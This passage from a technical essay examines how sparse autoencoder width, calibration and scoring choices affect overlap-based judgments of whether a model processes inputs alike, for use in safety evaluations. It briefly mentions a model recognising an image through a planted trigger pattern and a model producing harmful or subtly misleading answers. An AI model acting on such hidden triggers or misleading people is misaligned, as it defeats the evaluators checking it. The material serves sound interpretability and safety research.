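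The log₂ D term limits the width. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) instead uses the number of active latents as the penalty, which extra width alone does not increase.

With 7 bits per activation strength, a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly takes 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one latent ever active. *Interpretability as Compression* gives 13,993 bits for this case. When a reader of the paper's earlier online version could not reproduce that figure, the reply explained that it came from multiplying by the 7 bits. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE takes. The comparison is rough because the SAE explains only 93% of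 the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

### When splitting stops paying

A small example shows how this rule differs from a preference for sparsity. Suppose a model represents two yes/no properties, A and B, each with its own direction. One SAE has a latent for each property, and both latents fire when both properties are present. Another SAE has three latents that never fire together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the combination. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two properties and p_AB is the probability that they occur together, the average numbers of active latents are

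two latents: p_A + p_B

three latents: p_A + p_B − p_AB

The three-latent SAE is therefore sparser whenever the properties ever occur together. The description length depends instead on the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the average number of bits needed to report whether an event of probability p has happened:

two latents: H(p_A) + H(p_B)

three latents: H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

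Suppose each property occurs on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 1%. The two latents then need 0.938 bits per token and the three need 0.954, so splitting increases the total. If the properties occur together on 5% of tokens, the two latents still need 0.938 bits but the three need only 0.859. The totals are equal when the properties occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of about 0.16.

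Suppose one input has only A and another has both A and B. With two latents, the inputs share one of the two, so their overlap is 0.5, but with three latents they share none. An evaluator who follows the rule would get an overlap of 0.5 if the properties occur together on 2% of tokens and 0 if they occur together on 3%, even if the model handles A identically in both inputs. Description length limits splitting, but the limit depends on how often properties occur together in the text.

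The rule gave sensible results on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error. In narrow SAEs with many active latents, the latents represented small fragments of digits. In very wide ones, they looked like whole digits memorised from the training images. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents represented strokes that many digits share. The paper also cites Bricken and colleagues, who found that a related measure dipped at dictionary sizes matching the true number of features in artificial data. These results suggest that the rule can find reusable parts, but neither experiment tested whether a network processes two inputs in the same way.

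The choice also depends heavily on the error tolerance. The formula can be applied to the eight GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, again with 7 bits per activation strength:

| Largest error allowed | Dictionary with the shortest description | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 3,072 | 788 |
| 1.50 | 12,288 | 904 |
| 1.25 | 49,152 | 958 |

Each time, the winner is the smallest dictionary that meets the tolerance, because L0 hardly changes over this range. A proper search would also vary the sparsity at each width, which could change the winners. But someone would still have to choose the tolerance, and nothing about shared processing determines whether it should be 2.00 or 1.25.

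An ordinary SAE may not give the shortest description. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that, on an image model's activations, a method that activates latents in small blocks needed fewer bits than an SAE at every dictionary width tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions worked best.

### Scaling laws and the training budget

Reconstruction error gives even less guidance on where to stop. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. They fitted a formula for the error of a fully trained SAE with n latents, of which k are active:

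L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The second term does not depend on n, so this error remains however wide the SAE is. With the paper's fitted values and 32 active latents, it is about 0.20, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks in proportion to n^−0.163, so each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of it. The predicted total falls smoothly from 0.51 for 16,384 latents to 0.40 for 262,144 and 0.30 for about 16.8 million, with no bend in the curve that could mark the right level of detail.

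In practice, the compute needed for training limits the width. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for full training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary takes about 57% more tokens. The compute per token also roughly doubles, so the total compute is about three times as high.

Gao and colleagues also considered choosing the dictionary size that gives the lowest error for a given amount of computation, but called this "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Researchers use SAEs for their latents, and a wider dictionary can lower the error without improving the latents. The team also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, so a width chosen this way for one model would not suit a larger one.

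A high reconstruction score can hide a large drop in prediction performance. The SAE with 16 million latents preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's prediction performance, relative to a baseline that sets the activations to zero. But with the SAE's reconstruction replacing the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The "performance recovered" figures for the GPT-2 dictionaries use the same baseline, so their values of up to 0.980 may also understate how much performance was lost.

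Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the latents match the features, either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares five SAE designs, all with 4,096 latents, on artificial activations built from known features. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly, while Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction.

### Benchmarks favour different widths

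Benchmarks test SAEs on several tasks, so they might show which width works best overall. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used eight measures to evaluate over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

Larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better, and a language model could describe their latents more accurately. But absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also got worse at spurious correlation removal, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. In this test, researchers train a classifier on biased data so that it relies on gender when it should detect a person's profession. They then ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. A wide SAE may spread gender over many latents, so removing a few leaves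 much of the bias in place, but ablating more latents did not reverse the trend.

For ordinary SAEs, the widest dictionary is therefore best for reconstruction and the narrowest is best for avoiding absorption. Karvonen and colleagues warn against merging the measures into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, which may have disadvantaged the larger ones.

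Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using the spurious correlation test to evaluate SAEs. He ran the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 500 latents ablated, the scores of two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.086 for a single run of each to reliably separate them, which is large compared with the average score of 0.351. Scores on this version of the test also fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better.

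Chanin did not examine the absorption measure, so that result stands. It is also the more relevant result for overlap, because absorption can remove a latent that two inputs should share. But the benchmark measures absorption only for first letters, and none of the eight measures compares how a model processes two inputs.

Researchers choosing a width for their own project often weigh several such measures against each other. *Med-SegLens* (2026) studies networks that mark out regions in medical images, and tests dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation vector. The smallest had broad latents that were harder to interpret, and the largest had many dead latents, so the researchers chose 16. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) studies networks that store images as functions of position. It uses 4,096 latents, mainly because latents in larger dictionaries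 fired on smaller parts of the image, which helps show what a network stores where. But two positions in an image are then less likely to share a latent, so a width chosen for this purpose can distort measurements of overlap.

### Calibrating on pairs with known answers

Leask and colleagues advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task, but their methods do not identify that width. An evaluator who wants to use overlap therefore needs to test each width on pairs of inputs whose processing is known from other evidence.

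Such pairs could come from a small network that performs a known algorithm, like the parity network that Bereska and colleagues studied, because a researcher can tell which inputs call for the same computation. But knowing the best width for a tiny network helps little in choosing one for a language model. Pairs could also come from fine-tuning a model, as Johnston and colleagues did, so that two questions that differ only in the name call for different rules. That gives known pairs for the fine-tuned model, but the original model may not process anything that way.

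Causal interventions can provide pairs of inputs with known answers for the model under evaluation. For example, a researcher could copy part of the model's internal state from one input to another and check whether the output changes as it should if both inputs use the same mechanism. Choosing that part without the SAE is best, because if the same latents both define the known answers and produce the overlap scores, the calibration partly tests the SAE against itself.

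Artificial activations allow a more limited check. *SynthSAEBench* uses 128 four-level trees of features, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is. If two activations have different features at the bottom of a tree but the same parent, they share the three features above, so their true overlap within that tree is three of five features, or 0.6. An SAE whose bottom-level latents had absorbed everything above them would give an overlap of 0. A researcher could measure this error at each width, but the test would cover only shared features, not shared processing, because no model computes anything from these activations.

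The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. If all the "same" pairs are paraphrases and all the "different" pairs are about unrelated subjects, almost any width will separate them. The useful pairs are those that look different but use the same mechanism, and those that look alike, or even produce the same output, but use different mechanisms. The two "airplane" images from Keenan and colleagues are an example of the second kind, because one is recognised by its content and the other by a planted pattern.

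The evaluator then computes the overlap of every pair at every width and counts the errors at each possible cut-off. The table shows invented results for 100 pairs of each kind. The last three columns give the total errors when a wrong "same" verdict counts 1, 5 and 10 times as much as a wrong "different" one.

| Width | Cut-off | Wrong "same" | Wrong "different" | Equal cost | Five times | Ten times |
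|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 46 | 3 | 49 | 233 | 463 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 34 | 114 | 214 |
| 16,000 | 0.3 | 18 | 9 | **27** | 99 | 189 |
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 6 | 31 | 37 | **61** | 91 |
| 65,000 | 0.3 | 7 | 38 | 45 | 73 | 108 |
| 65,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 71 | 75 | **80** |

The best choice, in bold, depends on how serious each kind of error is. The evaluator also has to choose the cut-off and the width together. At a cut-off of 0.3, the smallest dictionary seems far too permissive, but raising the cut-off to 0.5 removes more than half of its wrong "same" verdicts.

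### Which error costs more

A wrong "same" verdict is usually the more dangerous error in a safety argument, because the evaluator applies a good test result to an input that the model processes differently and may never test the case where the model misbehaves. A wrong "different" verdict only leads to an unnecessary test, but too many of them make the method useless. In the last row of the table, the evaluator would have to test 70% of the inputs that earlier tests already cover.

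Once a test has found a failure, the more serious mistake is to judge two inputs different when they are similar. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt, and the evaluator wants to know which other prompts are affected. Wrongly judging a prompt to be different would make the failure look more isolated than it is. An evaluator may therefore need a lower overlap cut-off for tracing failures than for extending good results.

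The chance that a "same" verdict is wrong also depends on the proportion of new pairs that the model processes differently, not only on the error rates in the table. With 16,000 latents and a cut-off of 0.3, the evaluator gets a "same" verdict for 18% of the different pairs and 91% of the same pairs. If half of the new pairs are different, about 17% of the "same" verdicts are wrong. If only a tenth are different, about 2% are wrong. The evaluator rarely knows this proportion, since finding it is much of the reason for the evaluation.

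### Why the choice has to come first

The evaluator should fix the width and cut-off before seeing the scores of the new inputs. Otherwise, they can keep trying SAEs until one gives the verdict they want, perhaps without meaning to. At a cut-off of 0.3, the SAEs at the three widths in the table wrongly label 46%, 18% and 7% of the different pairs "same". If the evaluator accepts a "same" verdict from any of them, the error rate on these pairs is between 46% and 71%, depending on how much the SAEs' mistakes overlap, and 59% if the mistakes are independent.

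A milder version of this problem affects the calibration. If the evaluator tries many combinations, the one with the fewest errors probably did well partly by luck, so its error rate has to be measured again on known pairs that weren't used to choose it. A safety argument may need many such pairs. Even if 100 pairs known to differ produce no wrong "same" verdict, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The calibration also applies only to the trained SAE it was done on, not to every SAE of that width, because training with a new random seed can replace many of the latents.

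### Inputs unlike the known pairs

A cut-off that works on the known pairs may fail on unfamiliar inputs because chance overlap differs. In Karne's comparisons, for example, with a cut-off of 0.25, the average unrelated pair of a Serbian and an English sentence would count as "different processing", but the average unrelated pair of Serbian sentences, one in each alphabet, would count as "same processing".

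Other changes lower the score. Karne's latents fired less reliably on Serbian inputs, so if the known pairs are all in English, the cut-off may be too high for Serbian and produce unnecessary "different" verdicts. Because some changes raise the score and others lower it, adding a fixed margin is not enough to make a cut-off safe for new kinds of input.

Known pairs are also unusual because someone has worked out how the model processes them, so they probably involve simpler mechanisms than most inputs do. A width that separates two arithmetic rules may not separate honest advice from subtly misleading advice.

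An evaluator can test part of this risk by leaving out whole families of inputs, such as code or a particular language. They would choose the width and cut-off using every family except one, measure the errors on the one left out, and repeat this for each family. If the error rate rises sharply whenever a family is left out, the calibration doesn't carry over even between kinds of input that the evaluator understands. A low error rate is some evidence that the calibration carries over to similar inputs, but the test can't cover mechanisms in the model that nobody has discovered yet.

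## Can overlap be measured without settling on one width?

An evaluator can avoid relying on a single dictionary size by reporting the overlap at several sizes, using an SAE that contains dictionaries of several sizes, or changing the score so that different but similar latents count as partly shared. These methods reduce the influence of width, but they introduce other choices that affect the score.

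### Overlap as a curve

To draw an overlap curve, an evaluator encodes the same two inputs with SAEs of several widths, all for the same layer, and plots the overlap against width. Two reference curves make the result readable. One shows the average overlap of unrelated inputs, which is the chance level. The other shows pairs that differ as little as possible, such as close paraphrases, because even these probably lose overlap as latents become less reliable in wider dictionaries. The pair's relative overlap is its position between the two:

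(J − J_unrelated) / (J_paraphrase − J_unrelated)

The table gives invented scores for three pairs that start out equal, with the relative overlap in brackets.

| Width | Paraphrases | Unrelated | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.51 (0.50) |
| 16,000 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.48 (0.50) | 0.40 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.15) |
| 65,000 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.44 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.21) | 0.46 (0.53) |
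| 262,000 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.41 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.08) | 0.22 (0.19) |

Pair A loses a fifth of its raw overlap, but its relative overlap stays flat. This suggests that the latents the inputs share either don't split over this range or split into children that both inputs activate. A flat curve doesn't establish shared processing, because two sentences that use "bank" in different senses might also give a fairly flat curve, since they can keep sharing the latents that respond to both senses.

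Pair B's falling curve suggests that the inputs share broad properties but differ in narrower ones. The width at which the overlap drops roughly indicates how fine the difference is. The curve can't show whether the model uses that difference, and absorption can produce the same fall.

Pair C's curve is irregular, so steady splitting can't explain it. A broad latent can disappear and return as the dictionary grows, but repeated jumps are more likely to come from differences between training runs. To check, the evaluator needs several SAEs of each width trained with different random seeds, so three seeds at four widths would require twelve SAEs. If scores vary as much between seeds as between widths, the curve isn't evidence of an effect of width.

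The SAEs also need the same L0 (the number of active latents per token), because changing L0 can replace about as much of a dictionary as enlarging it does. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) instead kept the active fraction constant across sizes, with 64 active latents out of 16,384, 128 out of 32,768 and 256 out of 65,536. If all latents fired equally often, this would hold chance overlap at about 0.002. But the largest dictionary has four times as many active latents per token as the smallest, so a change in overlap could come from that difference. For an overlap curve, fixing L0 and measuring the chance level at each width is better.

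SAEs with the same average L0 can still activate different numbers of latents on particular inputs. If one input activates 20 latents and the other activates 40, their overlap can't exceed 0.5, even if all 20 are among the 40.

An evaluator also needs a rule for turning the curve into a verdict. A cautious evaluator could call a pair "same" only if it gets that verdict at every width. In the invented calibration results for 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a cut-off of 0.3, this rule would wrongly call at most 7 of the 100 different pairs "same" and wrongly separate between 38 and 50 of the 100 pairs that the model processes the same way. The widest SAE alone made 7 errors of the first kind and 38 of the second, so adding the other two helps only if at least one of them gives a "different" verdict on some of those 7 pairs.

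### Several dictionaries in one SAE

A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, avoids separate training runs for each size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* puts the latents in a fixed order and chooses several sizes m. For each size, the first m latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If latent i has activation f_i(x) and decoder direction d_i, and b is the constant vector in the reconstruction, the loss is

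L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − b − Σ_{i≤m} f_i(x) d_i‖² + α L_aux

where L_aux is a term that revives unused latents. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute to only one. This favours general latents at the start of the order.

The earlier example of "starts with S" and "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent but not the "short" latent. On "short", the activation is g + s and the general latent fires at 1 − δ, where δ is the degree of absorption, so the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1 − δ)g. Its squared error is 1 + δ², which rises from 1 without absorption to 2 with full absorption. An ordinary SAE is penalized only for errors in its full reconstruction, which is perfect for every δ.

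Some absorption can still lower the total loss if the SAE also has a penalty of λ times the sum of all activations. Absorption then reduces the penalty by λδ and raises the rest of the loss by δ². With the decoder directions held fixed and λ small, the total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2, so the general latent still fires on "short", but slightly less strongly than it should.

At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and training it with five dictionary sizes took about 50% longer.

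An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows how this could affect overlap. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent, so "she" and "Lily" no longer shared the general one. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent still fired on the name, so the two words shared that latent.

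### Reading the overlap level by level

An evaluator can measure overlap at each level of a Matryoshka SAE by encoding both inputs once and, for each size m, computing the Jaccard overlap between their active latents among the first m. Since the levels are parts of one SAE, a latent that both inputs share at one level stays shared at every larger level. Differences between seeds can't cause jumps in the curve of overlap against m, though another seed could give a different curve.

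The levels affect the score very unequally. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, an average of 22 latents were active among the first 2,304 (the smallest dictionary), compared with 32 in the full dictionary. The table uses these averages for two extreme cases, one where the inputs share every active latent in the smallest dictionary and no others, and one where they share only the active latents outside it.

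| Latents included | Average active latents | Only the smallest dictionary shared | Only the other latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4,608 | 25 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 9,216 | 27 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 18,432 | 29 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 36,864 | 32 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The overlap for the full dictionary therefore depends mostly on its most general latents. Two inputs can score above 0.5 without sharing any of the specific ones. The evaluator could score the latents added at each level separately, but each input has only two or three of these. If both inputs have three, the overlap can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.

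Someone still has to choose the levels. *Learning Multi-Level Features* reports that an SAE with three levels behaved more like an ordinary one. Ten levels slightly reduced absorption but preserved the model's predictions much less well. Giving more weight to the full reconstruction preserved predictions better but made absorption worse. Another version draws new sizes at random for each training batch, which would let an evaluator measure overlap at almost any size. It performed about as well as fixed sizes, or slightly worse.

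Hedging in the smallest levels can also distort the overlap. Chanin and colleagues found that it mixes correlated features into the encoder as well as the decoder. If a latent for one feature has picked up part of another, it may fire both on an input that contains only the first feature and on an input that contains only the second. The two inputs would then share a latent at the smallest level with neither feature in common. Changing the weights of the levels balanced hedging and absorption better but eliminated neither.

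### Do the levels form a meaningful hierarchy?

Measuring overlap by level assumes that early latents represent general concepts and later ones refine them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested the hierarchies in six SAE designs. They used image networks, so their results may not hold for language models. They treated one latent as the parent of another if it was usually active when the other was, and built a graph from these links.

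They then checked whether the graph made sense. A parent should be more abstract than its children, so the images that activate it should resemble each other less. Children of the same parent should be similar. A parent should also fire at least as strongly as its child on most images, and its activation should tend to rise with the child's.

An ordinary TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, although it isn't trained to form a hierarchy, but its activation strengths were inconsistent. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes had more consistent activations, but its parents were more abstract than their children only about as often as in randomly chosen pairs. On one image encoder, its graph contained about 1,000 latents, half as many as the TopK SAE's, and almost none were more than two levels deep. A Matryoshka SAE that nests limits on the number of active latents,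 rather than dictionary sizes, produced a deeper graph, with over 1,100 latents at the third level or below.

Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption in both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, where the parent feature stays active but tends to weaken as the child feature gets stronger. This doesn't affect a Jaccard score unless the parent stops being active, but it would affect a score that uses activation strengths.

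Their graph depends on which latents fire together, not on the order of the latents in the SAE, so the results don't directly test whether the first 2,000 latents are more general than the rest. They do show that a parent latent can group unrelated things. In one hierarchy, a latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools and billiards tables, probably because the image encoder had learned from captions. A picture of a swimming pool and a picture of a billiards table could therefore share the parent latent because of an ambiguous English word.

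Peter and Søgaard compared a Matryoshka SAE with ordinary TopK SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They also shrank a large TopK SAE by keeping only the latents with the highest mean squared activation. At smaller sizes, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations better than both the shrunken SAEs and the TopK SAEs trained at those sizes. It also better preserved the distances between inputs, although this test compared reconstructed vectors, not sets of active latents.

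However, the Matryoshka SAE's latents were harder to describe. The researchers had a language model explain each latent and then predict its activations from the explanation. The correlation between predicted and real activations was lower than for the TopK SAE. Within the Matryoshka SAE, the correlation was 0.74 for the innermost dictionary and 0.57 for the outermost.

*Learning Multi-Level Features* reports nearly the opposite on both points. Its Matryoshka latents were about as easy to describe as BatchTopK latents, while separately trained SAEs explained more variance at every size. Among other differences, Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens from layer 2, while the main SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features* used 500 million from layer 12. It is therefore unclear whether an inner level describes a model better or worse than a separate SAE of the same size.

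### Grouping latents into families

An evaluator can also keep one ordinary SAE, group related latents into families, and compute the Jaccard overlap over families instead of individual latents. A comma and a question mark that activate different latents would then still overlap if both latents belong to the same punctuation family.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found such families in SAEs trained on vectors that summarise scientific abstracts. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues linked pairs of latents by counting how often both fired on the same abstract and dividing this by how often one of them fired. They dropped links below 0.1 and kept the strongest links that connect the latents without forming loops. Each remaining link points from the more frequent latent to the rarer one, so a family consists of a general latent, the parent, and the more specific ones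 below it. They then removed the parents and repeated the procedure to find smaller families.

Depending on the dataset and the SAE, only 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family whose description predicted well when its latents would fire. The rest would be counted individually, so splitting could still change much of the score.

A larger problem is that the method relies on latents firing together. Children in these families often fire with their parent but rarely with each other, so if the parent has disappeared in a clean split, nothing links them. Absorption also breaks the link, because "starts with S" and "short" don't fire on the same word. The method therefore works best when the general latent is still active, which is when ordinary overlap needs the least correction.

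Zhang and colleagues avoided this by taking families from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and comparing decoder directions. Adding a family's parent direction to the activations of Pythia-160M raised the model's score for the parent category, such as "fruit", and subtracting it lowered the score. Adding a child's direction had the same median effect as adding the parent's. This supports treating related latents as equivalent when an evaluator wants to predict the general category, but it doesn't show that the latents for apples and bananas are interchangeable when the model has to name the fruit.

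### Full credit for similar latents

Instead of sorting latents into families, a score can give each pair of latents partial credit according to how similar their decoder directions are. If every direction has length 1, the cosine similarity of latents i and j is d_i · d_j. Weighting each pair by this similarity and by both activation strengths gives

K(x, y) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x) f_j(y) (d_i · d_j)

The terms with i = j give credit for latents that fire on both inputs. The other terms give credit for different latents with similar directions. To see what the total measures, let r(x) be the reconstruction of x without the constant vector:

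r(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Multiplying out the inner product of two such reconstructions gives

r(x) · r(y) = (Σ_i f_i(x) d_i) · (Σ_j f_j(y) d_j) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x) f_j(y) (d_i · d_j)

This equals K(x, y). With full credit, the score depends only on the sum of the latents' contributions, not on how the SAE divides the activation among them. Dividing K by the lengths of r(x) and r(y) gives the cosine similarity of the reconstructions, which is at most 1.

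An example with three latents shows the effect. They represent commas, question marks and formal writing. The comma and question-mark directions have a cosine similarity of 0.64, and both are at right angles to the formal-writing direction. A comma in a formal text activates the comma latent at 5 and the formal-writing latent at 3. A question mark in a formal text activates the question-mark latent at 5 and the formal-writing latent at 3. The inputs share one of three latents, so J is 0.33. The full-credit score is

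5 × 5 × 0.64 + 3 × 3 × 1 = 16 + 9 = 25

Another SAE might keep a general punctuation latent and represent the same comma vector with punctuation at 4, a comma-specific latent at 3 and formal writing at 3. The question mark would have the same punctuation and formal-writing activations, plus a question-specific latent at 3. All four latents are at right angles to one another. The inputs now share two of the four latents, so J rises to 0.50. The full-credit score is 4 × 4 + 3 × 3, which is still 25. Each vector has a squared length of 34, so the cosine similarity is 25/34, or about 0.74, in both dictionaries.

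Both SAEs give a total of 25, but 16 of those points come from two different but similar latents in the SAE with three latents, and from a shared punctuation latent in the other. The score alone doesn't identify the shared features either, because two inputs of the same length could also score 25 by sharing a single latent that is active at 5 on both and unrelated to punctuation. To identify the shared features, the evaluator has to examine the individual latents, which depend on the width.

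In practice, the total still varies somewhat between SAEs because reconstruction is imperfect. If e(x) is the error, then x − b = r(x) + e(x), and

(x − b) · (y − b) = r(x) · r(y) + r(x) · e(y) + e(x) · r(y) + e(x) · e(y)

K omits the last three terms, which can be large when an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The constant vector b can also differ between SAEs. In an artificial test by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE had only one latent for two independent features, and its b included the feature without a latent at a strength of 0.2, equal to how often that feature occurred. A wider SAE would have a latent for that feature, so its b could differ. Comparing full reconstructions after subtracting the same average activation for every SAE removes the problem of differing b.

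Comparing the original activation vectors avoids both problems and doesn't require an SAE. Bolik and colleagues provide some evidence about what this would lose. They grouped words by the cosine similarity of their activations and by the overlap of their active latents, then compared the groups with human categories such as birds. The best result with latents was worse than the best with activations. The two measures also ranked words somewhat differently, so overlap isn't just a noisier version of activation similarity. But activation similarity can be misleading as evidence of shared processing, because a large component that the model barely uses can dominate it.

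Partial credit keeps some information about the latents but still depends somewhat on width. For example, an evaluator could ignore activation strengths and count every active latent as 1. In the punctuation example, the similarity would then be 0.82 with the three-latent SAE and 0.67 with the other SAE, after the same scaling by length. Jaccard overlap ranked the two SAEs in the opposite order, at 0.33 and 0.50, so this version overcorrects for the split.

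Another option is to give credit only to pairs of latents above a similarity cut-off. A high cut-off brings the score close to ordinary overlap, while a low one counts many loosely related latents as shared. As with the threshold for SAE stitching, one value is unlikely to suit every model, so an evaluator would have to calibrate the cut-off on input pairs with known answers, just as they would when choosing a width.
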